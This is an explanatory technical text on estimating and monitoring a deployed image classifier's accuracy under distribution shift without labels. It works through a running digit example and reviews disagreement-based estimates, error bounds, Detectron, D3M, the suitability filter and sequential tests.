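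Training more models makes the result less dependent on one lucky or unlucky run. For each image, no more models can be right than gave the most common prediction. If six of ten models predict 7, three predict 1 and one predicts 9, at least four are wrong. Averaging this minimum over all the images and dividing by the number of models gives a lower bound on the models' average error. With two models this bound is the same as the one above, and with more it can be higher than half the average disagreement rate between pairs. If three models give three different answers for an image, every pair disagrees, so half the disagreement rate is 50%, but at least two of the three models (67%) are wrong.

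**Agreement between models gives no upper bound on their error**, because they can make the same mistakes. Two models trained on the same American handwriting may both read the 200 European 1s as 7s, which adds 10 percentage points to each model's error rate and nothing to the disagreement rate. The models may also all learn the same shortcut if it works across the whole training set, such as a grey background behind every diseased leaf.

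### Disagreement as an estimate of error

If two models both have an error rate of e, their disagreement rate can be anything from 0, when they make identical errors, to 2e, when they never err on the same image. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the disagreement rate is often close to e, which they call the generalisation disagreement equality (GDE). For networks that were trained on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and differed only in their random initial values, the average error rate was 33.7% and the average disagreement rate was 30.7%.

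The disagreement rate matched the error rate less closely when Jiang and colleagues used only 2,000 training photographs. Error rates then reached 50 to 60%, and for networks trained on the same photographs they differed from the disagreement rate by up to about 30% of that rate. A disagreement rate of 50% could therefore mean an error rate anywhere from 35% to 65%. In the digit case, the 10% disagreement rate on source images is close to the 8% error rate. If disagreement also matched error on the target images, the models' error rate there would be about 46%, twice the minimum that the bound guarantees.

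Jiang and colleagues prove that the equality holds, on average over training runs, if the runs are well calibrated as a group. The group's probability for a class is the share of runs that predict that class, out of a very large number of runs. The group is well calibrated if a class is correct for a share q of the inputs on which the group gives it probability q.

The proof is short for two classes. Take the inputs for which 80% of the runs vote for class 0. Two runs picked at random disagree on each of these inputs with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the group is calibrated, 80% of these inputs belong to class 0 and 20% to class 1, so the true label is distributed like the vote of one more run. A random run is wrong with probability 0.2 on the class 0 inputs and 0.8 on the class 1 inputs, so the expected error rate is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The disagreement and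 error rates are equal for any other vote share too, so they are equal overall.

Suppose a shift leaves 80% of the votes for class 0 but makes class 0 right for only half of these inputs. The disagreement rate is still 0.32, but the error rate rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Every run may vote for 7 on the European 1s, in which case the disagreement rate is 0 and the error rate is 100%.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The calibration has to hold on the target data, and checking that requires labels, which the owner could use to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement rate is the error rate the group would have if its own vote shares were the true label probabilities. The method is therefore closely related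 to average confidence, but uses vote shares instead of a single network's probabilities, and it has a similar weakness.

In tests of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, calibration worsened as the tests included images on which the networks disagreed more, even within the source data. It was worse overall on a collection that included images from elsewhere. The estimate is therefore least trustworthy when disagreement is high, as it is for the new digits. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement in these tests, and the calibration measures do not explain why.

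Under distribution shift, the equality sometimes holds and sometimes fails badly. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pre-trained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Garg and colleagues included the method in their tests of ATC. Its mean absolute error on the target datasets for the MNIST digits was 24.42 points, the worst of the methods compared.

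This result is a reason for the owner not to read 46% as the error rate. Because of the bound, 46% can overstate the two models' average error by at most 23 points, but understate it by as much as 54.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use disagreement differently. They don't assume that it equals the error rate, only that agreement and accuracy change in the same way from source to target. Earlier research had found that, for many shifts, a plot of many models' target accuracy against their source accuracy is nearly a straight line. Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement of pairs of neural networks in the same way and found that it often follows almost the same line:

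Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the lines straighter. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 92% into 1.41. The first equation needs no labels, so the owner can fit a and b to the agreement of several pairs of models. The second equation then converts known source accuracy into an estimate of target accuracy.

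One pair gives one point, so the owner of the digit classifier would have to train a few more networks to fit a line. Suppose the fitted line has a = 0.8 and b = −0.92. It then passes through the point for the original pair, which has 90% agreement on the source and 54% on the target. For the deployed classifier, 0.8 × 1.41 − 0.92 = 0.20, or a target accuracy of about 58%. The slope hardly matters because the classifier's 92% source accuracy is close to the pair's 90% agreement. Even with a = 0.5, a line through the same point would give 56%.

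A refined version also uses the deployed model's agreement with each of the others and needs at least three models. The table shows the refined version's mean absolute error in percentage points for some of the shifts Baek and colleagues tested, mostly with 150 or more networks per shift. R² measures how closely the pairs' agreement follows a straight line.

| Target data | R² | Agreement-on-the-line | Disagreement taken as error | ATC |
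|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 | 1.11 | 5.98 | 1.21 |
| ImageNetV2, a rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.993 | 2.06 | 6.70 | 1.14 |
| fMoW, satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 8.99 | 1.53 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 7.35 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17, images of cancer tissue | 0.226 | 5.47 | 6.79 | 11.93 |

The last two rows are the known exceptions among the main tests. Neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line there, and the estimates were off by about 5 points. They were still much better than ATC's, though average confidence had a slightly smaller error on the wildlife images (4.46). An owner can anticipate this kind of failure without labels by checking how well a line fits source and target agreement. None of the confidence methods has a similar check.

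The check misses some exceptions. On CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set, both lines were almost perfectly straight but had different slopes (0.77 for accuracy and 0.84 for agreement), and the mean error was 3.93 points. The two lines also don't match for other kinds of model, including random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression. Baek and colleagues have no explanation for why neural networks behave differently from these models.

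The fit cannot reveal errors that all the networks share. If every network classifies the 200 European 1s as 7s, they agree on these images just as they would if they were all right. The fitted line is therefore the same in both cases, even though true accuracy is 10 points lower when the networks are wrong.

Training dozens of networks takes less compute with 500 images than with a million. Owners can avoid training that many by saving copies of a single network at different stages of training and comparing those. This method had a mean error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2. Source agreement is harder to measure with a small dataset. With 200 held-out images, an agreement rate of 90% has a standard error of about 2 points. Adding networks does not average this error away, because every pair is compared on the same 200 images.

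### Training a model to disagree

Models trained from different random starts disagree only by chance. If the training procedure favours one rule, they may all learn it, even though another rule would fit the training images just as well. A stronger test is to train a second model to fit the source data while disagreeing with the deployed classifier on as many target images as possible. If the two models still agree on most target images, the source data largely determine how those images are classified, at least for models of this kind.

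Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron. The rival is the same type of model as the deployed classifier, and its training minimises, up to a constant factor,

Σ −log g(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ Σ ℓ(x̃ⱼ).

The first sum runs over the labelled training examples and is the usual penalty, where g is the rival's probability for the correct class. The second runs over the unlabelled target inputs, with

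ℓ(x̃) = −(1/(N − 1)) Σ log g(c | x̃),

where N is the number of classes and the sum covers every class c except the one the deployed classifier predicts. This penalty is lowest when the rival gives no probability to the deployed classifier's prediction and spreads it evenly over the other classes.

The weight λ keeps the rival from getting training examples wrong in order to disagree on target inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues set it to 1/(m + 1) for m target inputs. If agreeing on a training example is worth one point and disagreeing on a target input is worth λ, then disagreeing on all of 100 target inputs is worth 100/101 of a point, slightly less than agreeing on a single training example. They then train further rivals, each to disagree only on the target inputs where no earlier rival has disagreed. The disagreement rate is the share of target inputs on which at least one rival differs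 from the deployed classifier.

A flexible model can always learn to disagree with the deployed classifier on some inputs by memorising them. Detectron therefore repeats the procedure on unseen source inputs and compares the two disagreement rates. For example, the owner of the digit classifier could take 100 held-out images and 100 target images. If the rival models disagreed with the classifier on 20 of the held-out images and 70 of the target images, the difference would suggest a shift that matters for this classifier. If they disagreed on about 20 of each, a detectable change in the images, such as slightly different lighting, would be less worrying. Ginsberg and colleagues designed the test for very small samples and report that it does particularly well with as few as ten target inputs.

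They also prove a result for a simpler test, in which the rival is evaluated on inputs it did not see in training. Without a shift, the number of disagreements among n such target inputs has the same distribution as the number among n such source inputs, so the target number is equally likely to be larger or smaller than the source number. With n = 10, ties happen at least 17.6% of the time, so the target number is larger at most 41.2% of the time. If the true probability is higher than that, the inputs have shifted. Detectron doesn't hold back any target inputs for this evaluation, because the samples are too small to split, so the proof does not cover the test that people would actually run.

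The test doesn't justify a word as strong as "harmful". Ginsberg and colleagues use it for a shift that *may* weaken a classifier's performance, and they assume that P(Y | X) stays the same. A high disagreement rate shows that other rules fit the source data but give different answers on the target data. The deployed classifier may still have the right rule, as it does according to Anna's labels. A low rate doesn't prove that the classifier is safe either, because a rival model that must still classify American 7s as 7s may have to classify the European 1s as 7s too.

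**The penalty can fail to produce disagreement.** Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in Detectron's penalty when there are more than two classes (*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*). Suppose the deployed classifier reads a certain kind of digit image as 7, and agreement on it counts half as much in training as disagreement. The rival should then disagree. But the combined penalty is lowest when the rival gives probability 0.33 to "7" and 0.074 to each of the other nine digits. "7" is still the most likely class, so the rival agrees.

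Marchant and colleagues propose the penalty −log(1 − g), where g is the probability the rival gives to the deployed classifier's prediction. This penalty does not depend on how the remaining probability is distributed, so the rival can put all of it on "1" and disagree. They present a proof that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising their penalty always gives the largest possible disagreement. The claim appears too strong, because the probabilities in the digit example (0.33 and nine times 0.074) also minimise the new penalty, so minimising it does not guarantee the largest disagreement.

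In practice it did help. Marchant and colleagues measured how well Detectron separated shifted samples from unshifted ones on heart disease records with five classes of severity. The AUC rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 target records, and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. With 50, both versions were nearly perfect.

### An upper bound, with one assumption

A rival model can also give an upper bound on the deployed classifier's error, which plain disagreement cannot. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) defines the disagreement discrepancy between two models as their disagreement rate on the target minus their rate on the source. The two digit models disagree on 46% of the target and 10% of the source, so their discrepancy is 36 points.

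Now treat the true labelling rule as if it were another model. The deployed classifier's disagreement with it is simply the error rate, so

target error = source error + discrepancy with the true rule.

The last term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy of a rival, which they call a critic, trained to agree with the deployed classifier on the source and disagree with it on the target. Their assumption is that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule. The reasoning is that nobody chose the true rule to make this classifier fail, whereas the critic exists for that purpose. With probability at least 1 − δ, it then follows that

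target error ≤ source error + critic's discrepancy + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)),

where all the rates are measured on n_S source and n_T target inputs that were not used to train the critic, and the last term allows for sampling error.

Suppose the owner trains a critic on half of the target images, and it disagrees with the deployed classifier on 5% of the 200 held-out source images and 50% of the other 1,000 target images. The discrepancy is 45 points. For δ = 1%, the sampling term is 22 points, so the upper bound on the error rate is 8 + 45 + 22 = 75%. The corresponding lower bound on accuracy, 25%, is not much use. Most of the sampling term comes from the small number of held-out source images, and with 2,000 of them the term would shrink to 8 points.

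Rosenfeld and Garg deliberately use simple critics, which are linear functions of either the deployed network's features (the activations of a late layer) or its raw outputs. A critic that could memorise every image would always find a discrepancy near 100 points, making the bound useless, but one that is too simple may miss the true discrepancy and make the bound wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 collections of images with many kinds of shift. The table leaves out networks trained with one technique, discussed below.

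| Method | Mean absolute error (points) | Shifts on which true error did not exceed the predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Bound, critic uses raw outputs | 15.0 | 99% |
| Bound, critic uses all features | 28.1 | 100% |

An estimate that was too high as often as too low would score about 50% in the last column. The confidence methods score far lower because they usually overestimate accuracy. The bound almost never overestimates it, but its average distance from the true accuracy is at least twice that of ATC. Leaving out the sampling term reduced the mean error of the raw-output version of the bound to 8.3 points, and that version then held for 76% of the shifts.

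Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound. Unlabelled data cannot confirm it, but one can sometimes predict when it will fail. Some training methods use unlabelled target inputs to make source and target features hard to tell apart. A critic that uses those features can then hardly agree with the classifier on the source while disagreeing with it on the target, whatever the true labels are. For networks trained this way, the bound computed from raw outputs held for only 75% of the shifts.

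The bound also depends on how well the search for a critic works, because a poor search makes the bound look tighter than it should. Marchant and colleagues found that the penalty used by Rosenfeld and Garg has the same kind of flaw as Detectron's. When they repeated the experiments with their own penalty, it reached the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 cases. Even with the new penalty, bounds meant to fail very rarely failed more often than they should have.

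### How much must change before a prediction flips?

All of these methods require training more models. Detavernier and De Bock's robustness quantification instead measures how different another classifier would have to be from the deployed one to predict a different class for a given input. It applies to generative classifiers, which predict the class c with the highest joint probability p(c, f), where f stands for the features.

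Suppose a share ε of the learned distribution is wrong and could be replaced by anything. The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε for which some replacement could change it. The most damaging replacement puts all of its probability on the same features combined with the second most likely class. Let d be the difference between p(c, f) for the most likely class and for the runner-up. The runner-up catches up when ε = (1 − ε)d, so

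ε = d / (1 + d).

Unlike confidence, robustness depends on both the margin between the classes and how common the input is. Suppose a common combination of features has probability 0.09 with class 7 and 0.01 with class 1, and a rare one has 0.0009 and 0.0001. The confidence is 90% for both, but the robustness is 0.08/1.08 = 0.074 for the common combination and only 0.0008 for the rare one, where even a tiny mistake in the learned distribution could change the prediction. An owner might similarly combine confidence with a density score such as the SRS.

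Detavernier and De Bock also define a local version for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. This version allows a separate error of the same size ε in the class shares and in each feature's distribution.

The experiments tested both scores on artificial data with three classes and four features, using training sets of 25, 50 or 100 examples. The shift came from mixing the training distribution with a random one, which made up 0%, 20% or 40% of the total. For each of the nine combinations of training-set size and shift, 100 naive Bayes classifiers were trained and 1,000 test predictions were ranked by each score. A good score ranks correct predictions first, so accuracy is high among the top-ranked ones. The experiments compared both scores with confidence, entropy and three measures based on ten classifiers trained on random resamples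 of the training set.

With 100 training examples and no shift, the robustness scores did about as well as the others. As the training set shrank or the shift grew, the other scores got steadily worse at ranking the predictions, while the robustness scores got considerably worse only in the hardest case, with 25 examples and a 40% mixture. The robustness scores also varied less between training sets. The global version did better when the data were both scarce and shifted, and the local version did slightly better on small training sets without a shift.

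This is encouraging for small datasets, and a formula applied to one classifier did better than the measures based on ten retrained ones. But the evidence is narrow. The data were artificial, the features had at most four possible values, and Detavernier and De Bock say they still need to understand why the approach works. The score also ranks predictions without estimating how many are right. The owner of the digit classifier could not compute the score directly, because a network that outputs only class probabilities has no joint distribution to change. They would first have to train a generative classifier, and with 500 images it might well be less accurate than the network it was meant to check.

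## Deciding when a score should raise an alarm

The two digit models disagree on 46% of the target images, compared with 10% of the source images, and ATC estimates the deployed classifier's accuracy at 62% instead of 92%. Differences this large justify an investigation without any formal rule. Most changes are smaller, though, and the owner should set a rule before the new data arrive, because an owner who chooses the threshold after seeing the score can defend almost any decision.

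### Setting up the rule

The owner has to choose an acceptable loss of accuracy, a batch size, a reference distribution and a false alarm rate. The acceptable loss depends on how much harm errors do, so the owner cannot determine it from statistics alone. If the classifier's original accuracy is 92% and the owner accepts a loss of 5 points, a shift is harmful when accuracy falls below 87%. Larger batches make it possible to detect smaller changes but take longer to fill. The reference distribution shows how much the score varies between batches of held-out source images. These batches must be the same size as the target batches, because scores vary more in small ones. The false alarm rate is the share of unshifted batches that trigger an alarm. For a rate of 5%, the owner sets the threshold so that only 5% of reference batches exceed it.

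For example, the owner could count the images below the ATC threshold in each batch of 50. On source data, 8% of images fall below it, an average of 4 per batch. If 8% is exactly right, an alarm set at 8 or more such images would go off falsely for 4.4% of source batches. In the new digits the share is 38%, or 19 per batch on average, so almost every batch would trigger the alarm. If the share had risen only to 14%, the alarm would go off for 40% of batches. Using batches of 200 and setting the alarm at 24 would raise that to 82%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

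The reference is the weak point because the 8% comes from only 200 images. The true share could easily be 11%, in which case 18% of source batches would trigger the alarm at 8. Drawing more reference batches from the 200 images with replacement adds no information about the source. For an average such as mean confidence, a threshold set this way for a 5% false alarm rate gives a real rate of about 7% with batches of 50 and 31% with batches of 2,000. An owner with few held-out images should therefore use batches much smaller than the held-out set, or a two-sample test that allows for the sampling error in both.

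### Two ways to place the burden of proof

A rule like this raises an alarm only if the score would be unusual had nothing changed. If the batch is small, the score has to be extreme to count as unusual, so the lack of an alarm may only mean that there was too little data to detect a change.

A non-inferiority test instead presumes that the classifier is unsuitable, meaning that its accuracy has fallen by more than the accepted margin, until the data show otherwise. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. A small batch leaves the classifier presumed unsuitable, because it cannot provide enough evidence that accuracy has stayed within the margin.

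Suppose the estimated accuracy is 2 points lower on the target than on the source, and the owner accepts a loss of 5. If the estimates for single images have a standard deviation of 20 points, the two tests give these results at a 5% significance level:

| Source images / target images | Standard error of the difference | Test for a drop | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 50 | 3.2 points | No alarm | Inconclusive |
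| 200 / 2,000 | 1.5 points | No alarm | Suitable |
| 20,000 / 20,000 | 0.2 points | Alarm | Suitable |

In the top row, neither test has enough data, but only the non-inferiority test shows this. In the bottom row, the test for a drop raises an alarm about a loss that the owner has already accepted. Non-inferiority testing is the safer choice when using a bad classifier would do serious harm, as long as the owner can tolerate many inconclusive results.

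For the new digits, average confidence, DoC and ATC all estimate accuracy to be more than 5 points below 92%. A non-inferiority test based on any of these estimates would probably remain inconclusive no matter how many images arrived.

### D3M, an alarm based on disagreement

Detectron, the test of Ginsberg and colleagues, trains rival models on every new batch, which takes time and requires the training data to remain available. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which does all its training in advance. It works in three steps:

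1. **Train.** The last layer of the network produces a normal distribution for each class's raw number z, instead of a single value. The prediction is the class with the highest average probability over these distributions.
2. **Calibrate.** D3M draws a batch of held-out source inputs. For each input it samples the raw numbers, turns them into probabilities and picks a class at random according to these probabilities. The share of inputs for which the picked class differs from the prediction is one disagreement rate. D3M repeats the sampling 5,000 times and keeps the highest rate. Doing this for 1,000 batches gives the reference distribution.
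3. **Deploy.** D3M computes the same maximum for a batch of target inputs, and raises an alarm if it reaches the top α of the reference distribution, for example the top 10%.

The disagreements in this procedure are less independent than the word implies. If an image gets an average probability of 0.9 for "7", the randomly picked class differs from 7 in 10% of draws. Over a whole batch, the expected disagreement rate is exactly 1 minus mean confidence, unless the owner also applies a temperature. Taking the maximum of 5,000 draws mainly adds an allowance for chance. D3M is therefore close to a test for a drop in mean confidence, and it would miss the European 1s that the classifier labels as 7s with 0.99 confidence.

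Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other methods on three shifts that are known to lower accuracy: heart disease records from other hospitals, the rebuilt CIFAR-10.1 test set, and Camelyon17 tissue images from another hospital. The table shows the percentage of target batches that triggered an alarm, for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs at a nominal false alarm rate of 10%. The deep ensemble test compares the entropy of predictions from a group of separately trained networks. The last three columns are shift tests. One compares the classifier's outputs, another compares distances between features, and the third measures how well a second classifier can tell source from target. The table omits two other shift tests that did not come first in any row.

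| Data and batch size | D3M | Detectron | Deep ensembles | Classifier outputs | Feature distance | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, 10 | 38 ± 19 | 24 ± 4 | 13 ± 3 | 13 ± 3 | 11 ± 3 | 15 ± 4 |
| Heart, 20 | 25 ± 28 | 57 ± 5 | 32 ± 5 | 22 ± 4 | 36 ± 5 | 51 ± 5 |
| Heart, 50 | 69 ± 33 | 82 ± 4 | 64 ± 5 | 46 ± 5 | 66 ± 5 | 98 ± 1 |
| CIFAR, 10 | 40 ± 10 | 37 ± 5 | 33 ± 5 | 7 ± 3 | 5 ± 2 | 3 ± 2 |
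| CIFAR, 20 | 45 ± 10 | 54 ± 5 | 52 ± 5 | 5 ± 2 | 3 ± 3 | 4 ± 2 |
| CIFAR, 50 | 74 ± 12 | 83 ± 4 | 68 ± 5 | 12 ± 3 | 4 ± 2 | 4 ± 2 |
| Tissue, 10 | 89 ± 20 | 97 ± 2 | 14 ± 3 | 16 ± 4 | 16 ± 4 | 11 ± 3 |
| Tissue, 20 | 93 ± 5 | 100 ± 0 | 26 ± 4 | 38 ± 5 | 40 ± 5 | 59 ± 5 |
| Tissue, 50 | 99 ± 2 | 96 ± 2 | 82 ± 4 | 87 ± 3 | 89 ± 3 | 59 ± 5 |

On CIFAR-10.1, the three shift tests raised an alarm about as often as they would have without any shift. D3M, Detectron and deep ensembles detected the same change in most batches of 50. A classifier's uncertainty can evidently reveal a loss of accuracy before a general test detects that the images have changed.

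D3M and Detectron did about equally well overall, but D3M's results varied far more. On the heart records, D3M's detection rate was 69% for batches of 50, with a standard deviation of 33 points between training runs. With batches of 200, its detection rate was at least 99% on all three datasets. The reported ± figures may exaggerate the difference in variation. Nguyen and colleagues describe them all as standard deviations over ten runs, but nearly all the figures for the other methods match √(p(1 − p)/100), the sampling error from 100 tests with detection rate p. The other methods' figures may therefore leave out the variation between training runs.

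The comparison favours D3M in two ways. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on fresh source data, a filter that an owner can also apply with enough held-out data. They also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts used in the comparison, which an owner waiting for an unknown shift cannot do.

A test of D3M on harmless change used hospital records and a model that predicts death within 14 days of admission. The model's performance hardly fell over the years after training, and D3M raised few alarms. When a model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and patients over 85 were added to the test data, performance fell and D3M detected the drop.

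Nguyen and colleagues also prove limits on false and missed alarms for an idealised version with two classes, assuming that the labelling rule stays the same. These limits are of little use for small datasets. The limit on false alarms contains a term proportional to exp(d − nε²), where n is the number of training examples, ε is below 1 and d measures the flexibility of the model type. With 500 examples, nε² is below 500, but d is typically much larger than that for a neural network, so the exponential is enormous.

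### The suitability filter

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) applies non-inferiority testing to classifiers. The filter returns "suitable" or "inconclusive" for a whole batch, never "unsuitable".

The filter needs an estimate of how likely each prediction is to be correct. To produce it, the developer sets aside labelled source data that was not used to train or test the classifier. For each example, the filter computes 12 signals from the classifier's outputs, such as confidence, entropy and the gap between the two largest raw outputs. The developer then trains a logistic regression to predict from these signals whether the classifier is right. More complex models did no better in the tests.

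The filter applies this correctness estimator to the labelled test data and to the user's unlabelled data. The mean of each set of estimates is an estimated accuracy, μ. With an accepted margin m, the test computes

t = (μ_target + m − μ_source) / √(s²_target/n_target + s²_source/n_source),

where s² is the variance of the estimates and n is the number of inputs. If t is large enough, the filter returns "suitable". This is Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to differ in size and variance.

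Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three collections from WILDS, a benchmark of realistic distribution shifts. They set m to zero, so a dataset counted as suitable only if the classifier was at least as accurate on it as on the test data. At a 5% significance level, the results were:

| User data | Correct decisions | Unsuitable datasets approved |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, same period as training | 81.8% | 2.7% |
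| Satellite images, later years | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| Cell images, same experiments | 100% | 0% |
| Cell images, new experiments | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Online comments, by group mentioned | 93.3% | 0.2% |

The cell images were an easy case because accuracy ranged from about 2% to 50% depending on the cell type and experiment. The satellite images were harder. In about 8,400 of the nearly 29,000 experiments, accuracy was at least 3 points lower than on the test data, and the filter never approved the dataset. It also often withheld approval when accuracy was up to 3 points higher, as expected from a test that requires proof. The number of experiments overstates the evidence because they reused 46 groups of images and three trained models in different combinations. The smallest group had 666 images, so the results do not show how well the filter would work with 50.

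**The guarantee depends on calibration.** Let δ be the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. Pouget and colleagues prove that the filter approves an unsuitable dataset with probability at most α if it replaces the margin m with

m′ = m + δ_source − δ_target.

The proof also assumes independent, normally distributed estimates. Suppose the correctness estimator correctly estimates 92% accuracy on the source but estimates 91% on the new digits, where the true accuracy is 81%. The estimated loss is 1 point, but the true loss is 11. With m = 5, the filter would approve the classifier if the batch were large enough. The corrected margin is 5 + 0 − 10 = −5, so the filter would approve the classifier only if its estimated accuracy were at least 5 points higher on the target than on the source. The formal definition of δ in *Suitability Filter* has the opposite sign, which would move the margin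 the wrong way, but the paper's formula for measured errors matches the one used here.

Without target labels, δ_target is unknown, and Pouget and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible in that case. They ran their experiments without the correction. On the satellite images, the estimator often overestimated accuracy for user data, and by more as accuracy fell. However, true accuracy fell faster than this error grew, so wrong approvals stayed rare and close to the boundary. Other classifiers may not follow the same pattern. When the filter used only the standard deviation of the raw numbers, it approved 17% of unsuitable datasets from the training period and 81% of those from later years.

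The filter also addresses only covariate shift. To use it, the digit classifier's owner would have to split the 200 held-out images between training the correctness estimator and testing. One half would contain about 8 errors, far too few to fit 12 signals. A single signal would be more sensible, and in the satellite tests the largest raw number alone did nearly as well as all 12 signals together.

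### Sampling error in the digit case

Source accuracy has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200) = 3.8 points.

With 50 held-out images it would be 7.5 points, more than the entire loss that the owner is willing to accept. The share of target images above the ATC threshold has a smaller margin of error because there are 2,000 of them:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 2,000) = 2.1 points.

Reporting the ATC estimate as 62% plus or minus 2.1 points understates the uncertainty, because that margin treats the threshold as exact. The threshold depends on 16 errors among 200 source images, and another 200 might easily have produced 12 or 20. Four more errors would raise the threshold past four more source images, or 2% of them. If the share of target images in that confidence range is three times the share of source images, another 6% of target images would fall below the threshold, and the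 estimate would drop from 62% to 56%. To include this uncertainty, the owner can resample both sets of images many times and recompute the threshold and the estimate each time.

More target data would reduce only part of the error. With 20,000 target images, the 2.1 points would shrink to 0.7, but the source accuracy and the threshold would be no more certain. Average confidence would still give about 85% and ATC about 62%, because they assume different relations between confidence and correctness. At most one can be right, and a larger batch would make a wrong estimate look more precise. More held-out source images would make the threshold more certain but would not show which assumption holds on the target.

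### Testing every week

Suppose the owner tests a new batch every week at a false alarm rate of 5%. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%.

The owner should expect two or three false alarms a year, and people who receive many false alarms tend to stop investigating alarms. Tests that share a reference set are not quite independent, so a reference set that is unrepresentative by chance can cause a series of false alarms.

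A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each week. In the example with batches of 50, the alarm would then require 12 images below the ATC threshold instead of 8. This keeps the yearly false alarm rate below 5%, but if the share of images below the threshold rises from 8% to 14%, the chance of detecting it in any one week falls from 40% to 4%. The owner also has to decide in advance how many tests to run. Testing each week separately wastes information, since ten slightly unusual weeks in a row may be strong evidence of a change.

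Sequential tests avoid these problems by accumulating evidence. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) relates them to betting. Suppose the classifier's owner starts with one euro and bets against the claim that the classifier is still acceptable. If the claim is true, the odds are fair or unfavourable, and the balance has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros. The owner can therefore check the balance after every image and raise an alarm if it reaches 20 euros.

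Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, apply sequential testing to deployed models. They use a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that are all correct at the same time with a stated probability. Their method raises an alarm when the lower limit for the average error since deployment exceeds the upper limit for the error on the source data plus a tolerance, so small, harmless shifts need not trigger it. However, it needs the true label of each new input.

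Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace these labels with a second model that predicts where the classifier makes errors. Its predictions can be rough, because the method uses them only to flag inputs that are likely to be wrong. The reasoning starts from a simple fact:

error rate ≥ share flagged and wrong = share flagged − share flagged but right.

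The owner can count the flagged target inputs but cannot tell which of them the classifier got right. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use labelled source data to measure the share of inputs that are flagged but correctly classified, and assume that this share is no higher on the target data. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

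In the digit case, confidence below the ATC threshold could serve as the flag. On the source, 6 of the 200 images are flagged but right, or 3%. On the target, 38% are flagged, so the error rate should be at least 35% if the share of images flagged but right is no higher than on the source, before any allowance for sampling error. That assumption fails badly if flagged target images are wrong as often as flagged source images, 10 times out of 16. In that case, 285 of the 760 flagged target images are right, or 14% of the whole batch, and the true error rate is about 26%, well below the supposed minimum. An alarm would still be justified, but it would be false if nearly all the newly flagged images were right.

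Amoukou and colleagues report only small violations of the assumption in realistic tests, though they do not claim that it always holds exactly. They also found that the classifier was right on usually less than 25% of flagged inputs after a shift. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because even if that proportion stays constant, a fivefold increase in flagged inputs means five times as many correctly classified inputs are flagged.

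A small held-out set also delays the alarm. With 200 images and a 2.5% risk of error, the bound for the source data adds 9.6 points of uncertainty, and the test counts it twice. The lower limit for the target error is then 35 − 9.6 = 25.4%, minus an allowance that shrinks as more target images are seen. The alarm sounds only when this limit exceeds 8 + 9.6 + 5 = 22.6%, where 8 is the source error and 5 is the tolerance. The allowance must therefore fall below 2.8 points, which would probably take more than 2,000 target images. A more sensitive version would sound earlier because it counts only the source errors that were flagged, 5% instead of 8%.

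In tests on four tabular datasets with thousands of artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts that the same test found with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. Treating the predicted errors as true errors detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues also tested natural shifts by training a classifier of personal income in each US state and applying it to other states and later years. Only 1.9% of alarms were false in this test, but the method detected just 48% of harmful shifts. The proof limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the method will detect a failure.

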